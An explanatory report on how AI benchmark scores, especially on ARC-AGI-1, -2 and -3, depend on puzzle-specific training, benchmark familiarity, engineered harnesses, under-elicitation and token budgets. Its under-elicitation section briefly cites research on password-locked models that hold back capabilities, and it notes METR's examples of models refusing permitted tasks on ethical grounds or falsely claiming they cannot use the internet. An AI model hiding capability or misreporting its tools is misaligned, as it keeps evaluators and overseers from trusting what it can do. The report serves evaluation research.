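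The rules allowed this training, and the 300 puzzles are unlikely to explain most of the score. Everyone who entered the 2024 ARC Prize competition could use the same puzzles, and the winning entry scored 53.5% on the private set. The comparison is imperfect because the competitors used much smaller models and had strict hardware limits. Comparing o3 with a version that had never seen the puzzles would be a better test, but Chollet said at the time that ARC Prize had not tested such a version, so the size of the effect is unknown. The difference between the scores of o3 and GPT-4o therefore reflects an improvement in reasoning and possibly a difference in how much each model had trained on the puzzles.

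### Gemini 3 and the colour code

Language models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of digits, while people see each digit as a colour. ARC Prize (2025) tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Yet the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which match the official colour code. With ten colours, a random guess would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right, so the model had almost certainly recognised the benchmark.

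*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the puzzle games, describes how a developer could train a model on millions of grid puzzles. Because a computer can easily check the solution to such a puzzle, the developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process. If the hidden puzzles are of the same kind as the public ones, this training could greatly reduce, or even remove, the model's need to adapt during the test. The foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

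The colour code is weak evidence for this. ARC-AGI-1 has been public since 2019, and papers, program code and online discussions explain which digit stands for which colour. A model could learn the code from these texts without training on any of the puzzles. A developer could also train a model on millions of digit grids without naming a colour, and that model might never mention one. The remark shows that Gemini 3 had learned about the benchmark, but it reveals little about how much the model had trained on such puzzles or how far this raised its score.

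Extra work during the test still raised scores substantially in late 2025, which suggests that dense training had not removed the need to adapt. A harness from the company Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers, raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, according to Chollet and colleagues. Qwen3.8-27B scored 22.8% at low reasoning effort and 42.4% at a much higher setting. Some puzzles needed very little work, however. Gemini 3 Pro solved one from ARC-AGI-1 with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro may have been trained on similar puzzles, or this one may just have been easy for it.

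The first results on ARC-AGI-3 fit the foundation's view better. In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1% on it, despite rapid progress on the grid puzzles. But its games also require a model to explore, remember what it has tried and work out the goal for itself. A model that infers rules well from examples could still fail at these, whether or not it had practised on grid puzzles.

Models also improved at mathematics and programming competitions during 2025, so some of the progress on ARC-AGI probably came from better general reasoning. Chollet and colleagues agree that the progress is partly real but say they cannot measure how much familiarity with the benchmark contributed. Familiarity probably helped, but there is no good evidence that it entirely replaced adaptation to new puzzles. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with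 ARC-like puzzles and one without, and test both on the hidden set.

### Systems built for the competition

Preparation is easier to see in the yearly ARC Prize competition, because winners must publish their code and methods. Entries run without internet access, so they cannot call on models such as GPT or Claude through a company's servers. For ARC-AGI-2, each entry has twelve hours on four graphics processors to solve 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes per puzzle. Scores on the semi-private half of the puzzles determine the leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the private half decide the final ranking.

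NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private set. Long reasoning would have taken too much time, so they did most of the work in advance. According to NVIDIA, they used larger open models to generate varied puzzles, then trained small models on them. Nguyen and Trinh report 3.26 million training samples, including altered copies of the same puzzles. The main model had 4 billion parameters and produced the answer grid without writing out its reasoning.

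During the contest, the system trained the model again on each hidden puzzle, using that puzzle's few examples. This method, called test-time training, adjusts a relatively small set of added weights to fit the puzzle's rule. In the design that NVARC followed, the system then generates several candidate answers and ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each when the puzzle is rotated or reflected.

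NVIDIA says the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". The ARC Prize Foundation suspects a similar process in frontier models, with practice before the test replacing reasoning during it. Here, practice did not fully replace reasoning. Even after millions of samples, the system had to learn from each new puzzle, and it failed about three-quarters of the puzzles.

NVARC's system scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $0.20 per puzzle, which was impressive at that price. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at the time for $2.20 per puzzle, and it could also write software and summarise legal documents. NVARC's model was built for grids, so its score is evidence of skill at these puzzles and of little else.

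Even simpler systems can solve some ARC puzzles without being generally capable. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public test set, while GPT-4o, a more generally capable model, scored 9% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program uses built-in ideas about objects and shapes to guide its search for a short set of rules that reproduces the examples, and it scored 13.3% on the public test set of ARC-AGI-2.

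Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose sharply in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set, and that three other teams passed 85%. With 120 private puzzles, the standard error of Chen's score is about 2.6 points, so chance cannot explain the improvement over 2025. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes how Chen trained his system, but other entries from 2026 show which methods worked on the same type of puzzle.

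*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents a system that scored 87.22% on the leaderboard. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general open model that Frieder compressed to fit the contest hardware. Several copies of the model work separately on each puzzle, writing and testing programs that turn the input grid into the output grid. The system then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder also used records of the system's work for further training, and one of the final entries for each contest used the resulting weights. He attributes the result to a combination of many choices.

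| System | Preparation for the puzzles | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 | millions of generated samples, then training on each test puzzle | 24.0% | private |
| NVARC's model, as tuned by Nguyen and Trinh | the same, plus 1,920 records of real puzzles | 33.1% (average) | semi-private |
| Qwen3.8-27B, as tuned by Nguyen and Trinh | 1,036 of its own correct solutions | 44.0% | semi-private |
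| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as adapted by Nguyen and Trinh | puzzle data helped decide which parts of the model to remove | 56.7% | semi-private |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as used by Frieder | a system of program-writing agents, with further training for some entries | 87.2% | semi-private |

The highest scores in the table come from general reasoning models, not from the model with the most puzzle practice. This suggests that much of the progress since 2025 came from better open models and better ways of running them. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the systems differ in many ways. Nguyen and Trinh also made 189 runs on the same 120 hidden puzzles, so their best results may be slightly too high simply because they were selected from so many runs.

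The 2026 scores are therefore somewhat better evidence of general capability than NVARC's 24%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next can do many other things, and Frieder also used it in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, where his system scored 75.56% on the leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Chen came second in that contest. But Frieder built a separate procedure for each benchmark, and neither would necessarily handle a third kind of puzzle. High scores are also possible without a general model, since Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Because the winning code is public, other researchers could run these systems unchanged on tasks their makers never considered.

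### Practice as ordinary learning

Many people see nothing wrong with preparing a model for a type of task, just as students work through old exam papers and pilots train in simulators. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say explicitly that training on the test task, unlike training on the test's own items, is not malpractice. Someone who wants a model to fix software faults will be glad that it has practised on many of them. ARC Prize writes that AI can reliably automate a type of task when the model has enough knowledge of the area and a way to check its answers.

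Practice may also correct an unfair disadvantage. People come to a grid puzzle after years of seeing objects, shapes and symmetry, while a language model receives rows of digits. The public training puzzles exist to teach these basic ideas. Without practice on them, a model's low score might show only that it was unfamiliar with the format.

ARC Prize replies that people can reason about unfamiliar subjects, while AI reasoning remains tied to what the model knows. This contrast is probably too sharp, because human reasoning also depends on familiarity, though perhaps less than that of current models. In a logic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people fail to apply an abstract rule about letters and numbers, but do much better when a rule of the same form concerns the legal drinking age.

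Whether training on similar tasks makes a score less informative depends on what the score is meant to predict. Fixing the bugs in a software benchmark resembles the work programmers want done, so the skill a model gains from such training remains useful as long as new bugs are similar. Few people need grid puzzles solved, but the puzzles are useful for showing how a model handles problems it wasn't prepared for. Extensive training on similar puzzles weakens that evidence.

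Chollet defines general intelligence partly by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so the amount of training also matters when judging a result. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solvable by at least two members of the public with no special training, using only the few examples in the puzzle. NVARC's system used millions of practice samples and still solved only 24%. A system that needs this much preparation for each new type of task can be useful where someone is willing to provide it, but it will be less useful for problems nobody expected.

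## Prompts and harnesses built for one benchmark

Engineers can prepare a system for a benchmark without training the model. They put what they know about the tasks into the prompt and the harness, and the score still appears under the model's name.

### How knowledge gets into a harness

Suppose a model has to play an unfamiliar computer game, and an engineer who has played many such games writes the harness. The engineer might tell the model to press each key once and note what changes, and might add a tool that lists the differences between two screens so that the model doesn't have to compare them itself. A worked example, such as an annotated record of another game, can show the model how a good player explores. The engineer can also use control flow, the rules that determine what the harness does next, to make the model check each theory against earlier screens before it moves.

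A small change of this kind can decide whether a model succeeds. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, answer questions that require two searches. One question involved the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question in the second search, and the model never found the article it needed in 128 attempts. A revised harness instead searched for the name the first search had found. The model then found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. Another model, Claude Opus 5, rewrote the harness after reading records of earlier runs.

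This revision should help with many questions that require two searches, but not with fixing a bug. Other additions, such as the solution to one level of one game, are much narrower.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3 and their score

ARC-AGI-3 is a good place to study this kind of preparation because its games come without instructions on what the actions do or how to win. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Each game has several levels that add new rules, and the first is deliberately easy. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

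The score depends on how many actions a system uses. The human baseline for a level, h, is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, all of whom were playing the game for the first time. If a system completes the level in a actions, its score for the level is

S = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

A system that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets (1/2)², or 25%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for twice the actions. The cap of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper's printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.)

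Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A system that completes only the first three levels, using twice the baseline each time, gets 25% of 6/15, or 10% for the game. At the human pace it would get 40%, the maximum for those three levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so between moves a harness can let the model reread its notes, run programs or simulate hundreds of moves without losing points. *Continual Harness* (Karten et al., 2026) shows how much this matters by comparing two agent systems that ran the same Gemini model on the 25 public games. Hermes completed 70 levels but scored 8.25%, because it used 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline on those levels. The other system, also called Continual Harness, completed 64 levels but used 1.48 times the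 baseline, and scored 20.54%. It saved working routines and reused them on later levels, while Hermes kept writing similar programs from scratch.

### Tuning to the games and tuning to the format

The foundation wants its official scores to measure how well a model handles tasks nobody prepared it for, so it tries to exclude two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means building a system with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on those same games. Domain-specific overfitting means building a system to play ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training a model on similar games or by writing strategies for such games into the harness.

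The foundation demonstrated the first kind with a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also has an entry called "Human Intelligence Harness", apparently based on the same idea, on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where outsiders can list their own results. That entry scored 95.3%. The program proves that a system can get a perfect score on the public games without being able to learn a new one, but it does not show how any other system got its score. A harness that contains no recorded moves still has to work out which moves to make.

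*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a clear case of the second kind. The model writes a Python program that imitates the game, checks the program against everything it has seen so far, and uses it to plan its moves. The harness contains no information about any particular game and uses the same prompts for all of them, but its developer designed the whole procedure, including the checking programs, for ARC-AGI-3. With GPT-5.5, the harness scored 58.12% on the public games.

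"Overfitting" may be too harsh a word for this, because Frieder's high score in the 2026 contest suggests that the gain can carry over to new games of the same type. It is unclear whether such a system would do better at anything else.

### 97.1% on one game and 0% on another

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the benchmark's games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, lets the model write Python code to search its own record of the game. On a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with this one. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

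The foundation concludes that the model could perceive the games and send valid moves, since it did so on TR87 with the harness's help. The scores support this well, at least for that game. The foundation also concludes that engineered harnesses do not measure progress towards general intelligence, because success on games their builders have seen "does not translate to unseen environments". The two scores do not show this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games that the researchers had. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the 97.1% as a score on a known game, but the game was new to the researchers.

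Results from another harness are also evidence against a simple split between seen and unseen games. Symbolica, an AI company, had early access to the benchmark too, and its system had solved the same three games before the release. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists scores for all 25 public games, again with Claude Opus 4.6. The system averaged 34% on the three early games and 36% on the other 22. If the harness had mainly encoded solutions to the early games, its scores on them should have been noticeably higher, but three games are too few for a precise comparison.

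Symbolica's system also scored 69.21% on TR87 but only 0.22% on BP35, which may have been too hard for the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on BP35 in four harnesses, and the best score was 8.8%. Claude Opus 5 then completed all 25 public games, including BP35, in a harness built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026). A good harness therefore helped the older model on some unfamiliar games but not on others, partly because of the model's own limits.

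### Agentica, AVO and Strands

Several companies say that their harnesses are general tools that happen to do well on ARC-AGI-3. Symbolica's harness, Agentica, has a version for the games in which one copy of the model directs the work without playing. The directing copy sends other copies to play and report back in short summaries, so its own context doesn't fill up with grids. This system scored 36.08% on the public games for $1,005. Symbolica reports that the same model without it scored 0.25% for $8,900.

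In the discussion thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a reader noted that Agentica's makers denied this harness was specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. A former contributor described Agentica as a kit for building harnesses. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a general kit can run prompts written for a particular set of games.

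NVIDIA's AVO has a stronger claim to generality because it began in a very different field, speeding up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. In one project it worked for seven days and explored more than 500 ideas. It has a memory that persists across conversations and a supervisor that steps in when the main agent gets stuck. NVIDIA connected AVO to ARC-AGI-3 and, with Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 levels of the public games for a score of 100.00%.

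NVIDIA used the same agent for kernel engineering and puzzle games, but its engineers wrote a new part to connect the agent to the games. They wrote it after studying other ARC-AGI-3 systems and took several elements from VISTA, which had already succeeded on the same games. The result shows that a system from kernel engineering can work on puzzle games. But because NVIDIA did not run a plain agent through the same connection, it is unclear how many of the points came from the shared agent.

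Strands is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 over 25 games, the same number as in the public set. It describes the harness as the minimal one that developers use every day. The harness saves each grid as text in a log, which the model can search or analyse with its own code. The model wrote 734 scripts across the games.

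The published code contains more than the everyday toolkit. Its tools follow PRO-LONG, a harness whose makers had tested ARC-AGI-3 for the foundation before release. The code also prompts the model to write its next moves to a file in a set format, and prompts it again if the file is missing. The harness includes some domain-specific tuning, because the choice to keep a searchable log came from research on these games, but it gives no hints about any particular game.

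General agents without such preparation scored much lower, although with older models. The foundation adapted OpenClaw, an agent for everyday computer tasks, and gave it memory and code tools. OpenClaw scored 5.2% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. Nobody has published a run of OpenClaw with Opus 5, which would show how much of the difference is due to the model.

### Two changes in one comparison

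ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on the semi-private games, while Strands Agents and NVIDIA tested it with their own harnesses on the public games. Their scores therefore differ from the official one in both the harness and the set of games used. Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with the official score and concludes that a model without a harness leaves much of its intelligence unused. NVIDIA's subtitle also describes raising the model from 30% to 100%, though NVIDIA warns in the article that the gap does not measure AVO's contribution.

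Han and colleagues calculated from the official results for each game that Opus 5 scored 40.68% on the public games with the foundation's harness. The choice of games therefore accounts for about 11 of the 70 points between 30.16% and 100%. The other 59 come from a combination of the harness, higher reasoning effort and looser action limits.

The public games gave the higher score, which was not obvious beforehand. The ARC-AGI-3 paper calls them easier, while ARC Prize, in its current testing policy, calls them harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Opus 5's result fits the paper's description better.

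Han and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, changing the harness one step at a time while keeping the public games and the reasoning effort fixed.

| Harness | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with grids as text | 13.33% |
| Images instead of text | 47.32% |
| Longer limits on actions and time | 51.66% |
| One continuous conversation, condensed when it gets too long | 65.82% |
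| Two files for notes, with advice on how to model the game | 70.05% |
| Stored images that the model can reopen and enlarge | 94.10% |
| Exact colour values on request | 99.00% |

No step gives the model the rules of a game, and most would be useful in many visual tasks. The advice to build a compact model of the game and revise it comes closest to a strategy, and it added about 4 points. The size of each gain depends on the order of the steps. Switching from text to images added 34 points at the start, but when the researchers switched the finished harness back to text, the score stayed about the same. The images apparently no longer helped once the model had good memory and inspection tools.

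The foundation stops a run when a system has used five times the human baseline on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed at that pace earns only 4%. But stopping also prevents the system from reaching later levels, which carry more weight. Raising the limits on both actions and time added about 4 points here, so the effect is probably small but not negligible.

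### Where tuning begins

Every test gives the model some information about its task. Even the foundation's minimal prompt included the lines "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions on how to reply. The dispute is over how much more an engineer can add before the result reflects the engineer's work instead of the model's ability.

In July 2026, OpenAI got a much higher score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol remember more of its earlier work. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in reply, ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or "contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He could also accept companies using different settings from one another, as long as they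 clearly reported the settings and the cost.

This line is practical because outsiders can easily check whether a setting is open to every customer. It is harder to apply to the harnesses above. OpenAI's settings pass, and Agentica's prompts fail. AVO passes as an agent, but its connection to the games relies on knowledge of their format. VISTA fails because its makers developed it for ARC-AGI-3, although a tool for enlarging an old image contains no information about the benchmark. Taken literally, the ban on knowledge of the format would also exclude the foundation's own instructions on how to reply. The more important distinction seems to be between additions that help the model decide what to do and those that only let it see the game and send its moves.

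Critics object to excluding harnesses at all. *momom2's shortform*, an online post about the benchmark, compares it to forbidding chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. People also first added that technique from outside the model. The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives the same history and predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will end up inside the models. The foundation agrees that harness research is valuable, but it lists the results separately because they reflect human ingenuity as well as the model's.

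By September 2026 there was some evidence for the prediction. With the foundation's minimal harness, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than the frontier models of March. ARC Prize found that the model had invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, which it used in the notes it carried from move to move. When the foundation also let it run code in the PRO-LONG harness, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving guards and to compare its predictions with what happened. *Executable World Models* had described a hand-designed procedure for this kind of checking a few months earlier. The replays do not show whether GPT-6 Astra learned to build such tools from general programming experience or from practice on similar games.

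A model can also improve its own harness while it plays. Wang and colleagues started with a simplified version of VISTA and let the model add notes, skills and tools during each game. Claude Opus 4.8's average score on the public games rose from 43.3% to 77.5%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1% to 38.2%. The model discovered most of the game-specific knowledge itself during the test, and this ability is what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure. People still supplied the starting harness and decided what the model could change.

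### A frozen harness in an unforeseen domain

Experiments could settle much of this dispute. The makers of a harness would first freeze its code, prompts, tools and settings. Someone else would then choose a type of task the makers had not considered, and write only the interface the system needs to receive information and send actions. The same model would do the tasks in the frozen harness and in a plain one, with the same budget. If the frozen harness kept most of its advantage, its design would be general. If the advantage disappeared, the makers had tuned it to their original domain. If it scored below the plain harness, some of its built-in assumptions would be harmful elsewhere.

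No published study meets all these conditions, but several come close. Most use automatic tuning, in which a model repeatedly rewrites a harness after studying its failures. Wang and colleagues tuned harnesses this way on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark of command-line tasks, and tested them on 34 others. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. With so few test tasks, the study could have missed a real gain of a few points.

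Other studies found gains on new tasks of the same kind. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness tuned with GPT-5.4 raised the score of a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 70.2% to 73.6% on tasks not used in the tuning. In the *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), a harness for searching with text and images raised the score on held-out questions by 1.8 points and also improved results on three other search benchmarks. Neither study tested its harness on a different type of task.

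Kim and colleagues tested a harness on tasks somewhat further from those it was tuned for and found a clear example of a harmful assumption. They tuned it on three text classification tasks (diagnosing diseases from symptoms, naming criminal charges and predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions), then applied it unchanged to three others. With one attempt per question, it did slightly better than the plain harness on two of the new tasks. With 64 attempts, the share of questions it solved was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than the plain harness's on all three.

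One cause was that the harness used a prompt allowing several answers whenever a task had at least 30 short labels, the categories from which the model chooses. That suits criminal cases, which can involve several charges, but the rule also applied to bank customers' questions, each of which has exactly one correct label. When a customer living in the United States asked for a new card, the model gave two labels, one right and one wrong, and the grader rejected the answer.

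Tuned harnesses have had mixed results on more distant tasks. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a harness tuned on programming problems also improved answers on a knowledge test but had uneven results on a legal benchmark, and it calls the transfer "positive but selective". In *Bad Genius* (2026), the best harness from one question-answering benchmark, used with a different model, did exactly as well as an untuned one on a set of financial questions. VISTA did much better than minimal harnesses on browser games and visual puzzles from three other benchmarks, but its makers chose those benchmarks themselves and made small adaptations for them.

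Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, comes closest to the full test. He took an agent designed for ARC-AGI-3, removed the parts specific to its games, and ran the resulting agent with identical code and prompts on ARC-AGI-3, a set of mazes and Terminal-Bench. He then added one general instruction, to stop and report when in difficulty, and a simple program that responded by telling the agent to continue. These additions raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and reasoning effort. They also helped in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes but made little difference on Terminal-Bench. The improved runs cost more, so some of the gains may be due to extra computation.

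The version designed for ARC-AGI-3 still scored higher on those games, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the model no additional rules or solutions and only organised the work differently, for example by restarting a level automatically after a loss. The general agent had already read that it should restart after losing, but when Rodionov made the harness restart the level for it, the agent closed 34% to 60% of the gap. He did not run the specialised version on the mazes or Terminal-Bench, so it is unclear whether its advantage extends beyond ARC-AGI-3.

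## Scores that understate a model

Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that leaves its score below what it could reach, for example with a poor harness. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it, which are easy to confuse when a model scores low. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across typical examples of a task. It possesses the capability if it does so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating single French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out.

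### How a test hides ability

A harness may delete the early part of a long task, so the model loses track of what it has tried. It may also lack a necessary tool, such as a way to run code. A small token budget can end a run while the model is still making progress. METR (2024) lists many smaller faults in its guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities. For example, a bug can cut off part of the task instructions, or a model may refuse on ethical grounds or say it cannot use the internet when it has a working browser.

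Models can also do worse in a format that differs from their training. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a fully automated test of GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, which people normally use interactively. GPT-5 ended many runs with a short report and an offer to do more, although there was no user. The grader also rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR had to score those runs again.

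### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, although it had completed the game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what the company found in records of the model's attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each move, but the official harness discarded it after every action. On each new turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again.

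The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Writing out one screen of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens. In a longer game, the model lost its record of the early moves as well as its reasoning about them.

OpenAI reran the games through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, and turned on two settings. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarizes old parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

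On the 25 public games (the 7.8% was on the semi-private games), the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The drop in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation, since a model that remembers its conclusions doesn't have to reach them again before every move. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%, so the model still played less efficiently than people did.

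OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, and it chose the settings after studying the model's play. But both settings existed before the experiment and contain nothing about puzzle games, so they are unlikely to be tailored to these games. The VISTA experiments, which OpenAI did not run, also found a large gain for the same model when it worked in one continuous conversation with summaries.

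The right settings were not obvious even to testers in contact with the developer. According to The Decoder, Chollet said ARC Prize had "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test its models, especially compaction.

### Which errors came from the harness

Before OpenAI's experiment, ARC Prize had attributed low scores on ARC-AGI-3 mainly to errors in the models' reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the benchmark's semi-private games, and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 recorded runs, and then checked the findings by hand.

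In the most common error, the models noticed what an action did but did not work out how it helped to win. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated ls20 as the arcade game Breakout. Sometimes the models won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and it never recovered from the false theory.

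Some of these errors seem to be caused by lost memory. In ar25, GPT-5.5 described the game's mirror effect correctly but then tried ideas from Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A model that has to interpret the game from scratch on every turn could easily switch between ideas like this. The evidence is indirect, because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test. ARC Prize instead used a separate "analysis mode" that prompted the model to describe its thinking, and the model may have played differently there than in the scored runs.

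Lost memory explains Opus 4.7's errors less well. In cd82, the model had both facts within six steps, long before the harness would have dropped any screens, though the harness may have discarded the model's reasoning about those facts. In ka59, the model carried a false belief from one level to the next, and a better memory could have preserved that belief.

Results from other harnesses also suggest that memory was only part of the problem. Opus 4.7 had memory and code tools in OpenClaw, yet it scored far lower than the older Opus 4.6 did in Symbolica's system, where prompts and a division of labour helped it. The Claude models could therefore play much better than their official scores implied, but they apparently needed help organising the work as well as remembering it. Running Opus 4.7 twice on the same games, keeping its reasoning in one run and discarding it in the other, would show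 how many of its errors came from lost memory.

### Sorting failures before counting them

METR's guidelines set out a procedure for this kind of diagnosis. Evaluators first give the model suitable tools and basic training in following instructions. They then run it on a development set of tasks, review the failures and try to fix their causes. The final score comes from a separate test set.

The kind of failure determines what the evaluator may fix. METR calls a failure spurious if it has nothing to do with ability and the same simple fix would work on almost any task. The evaluator should correct spurious failures, such as cut-off instructions and ethical refusals, even during the final test. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. The evaluator should try to reduce real failures on the development set but leave any that occur in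 the final test. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task could hurt performance on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

Evaluators can stop working on the development set once they have dealt with all major types of failure, or with the five most important ones if new types keep appearing. A third party can then read the failed test runs and check how the evaluators classified them. The evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

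METR had not carried out a full evaluation with this method when it published the guidelines, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. It also warns that an evaluator may overlook a failure that would be easy to fix, or may excuse a real failure as spurious. Under the guidelines, evaluators can count a spuriously failed run as a success. This may be sensibly cautious in a safety test, but a run that ended in a refusal is no evidence that the model would have completed the task.

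Outside evaluators often cannot follow such a procedure fully. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that they often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's statements about elicitation as well as on its own tests and the model's reasoning.

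### Larger budgets

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured how scores change with the token budget, up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the full budget cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points, so each further gain required twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

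*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to other subjects. The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using one simple harness. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the harness told the model whether each answer was correct. The researchers compared each benchmark's usual budget, or their estimate of it, with a larger one.

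| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

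The gain on FrontierMath is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so a gain of 11.7 points means a model solved about 1.4 more problems on average.

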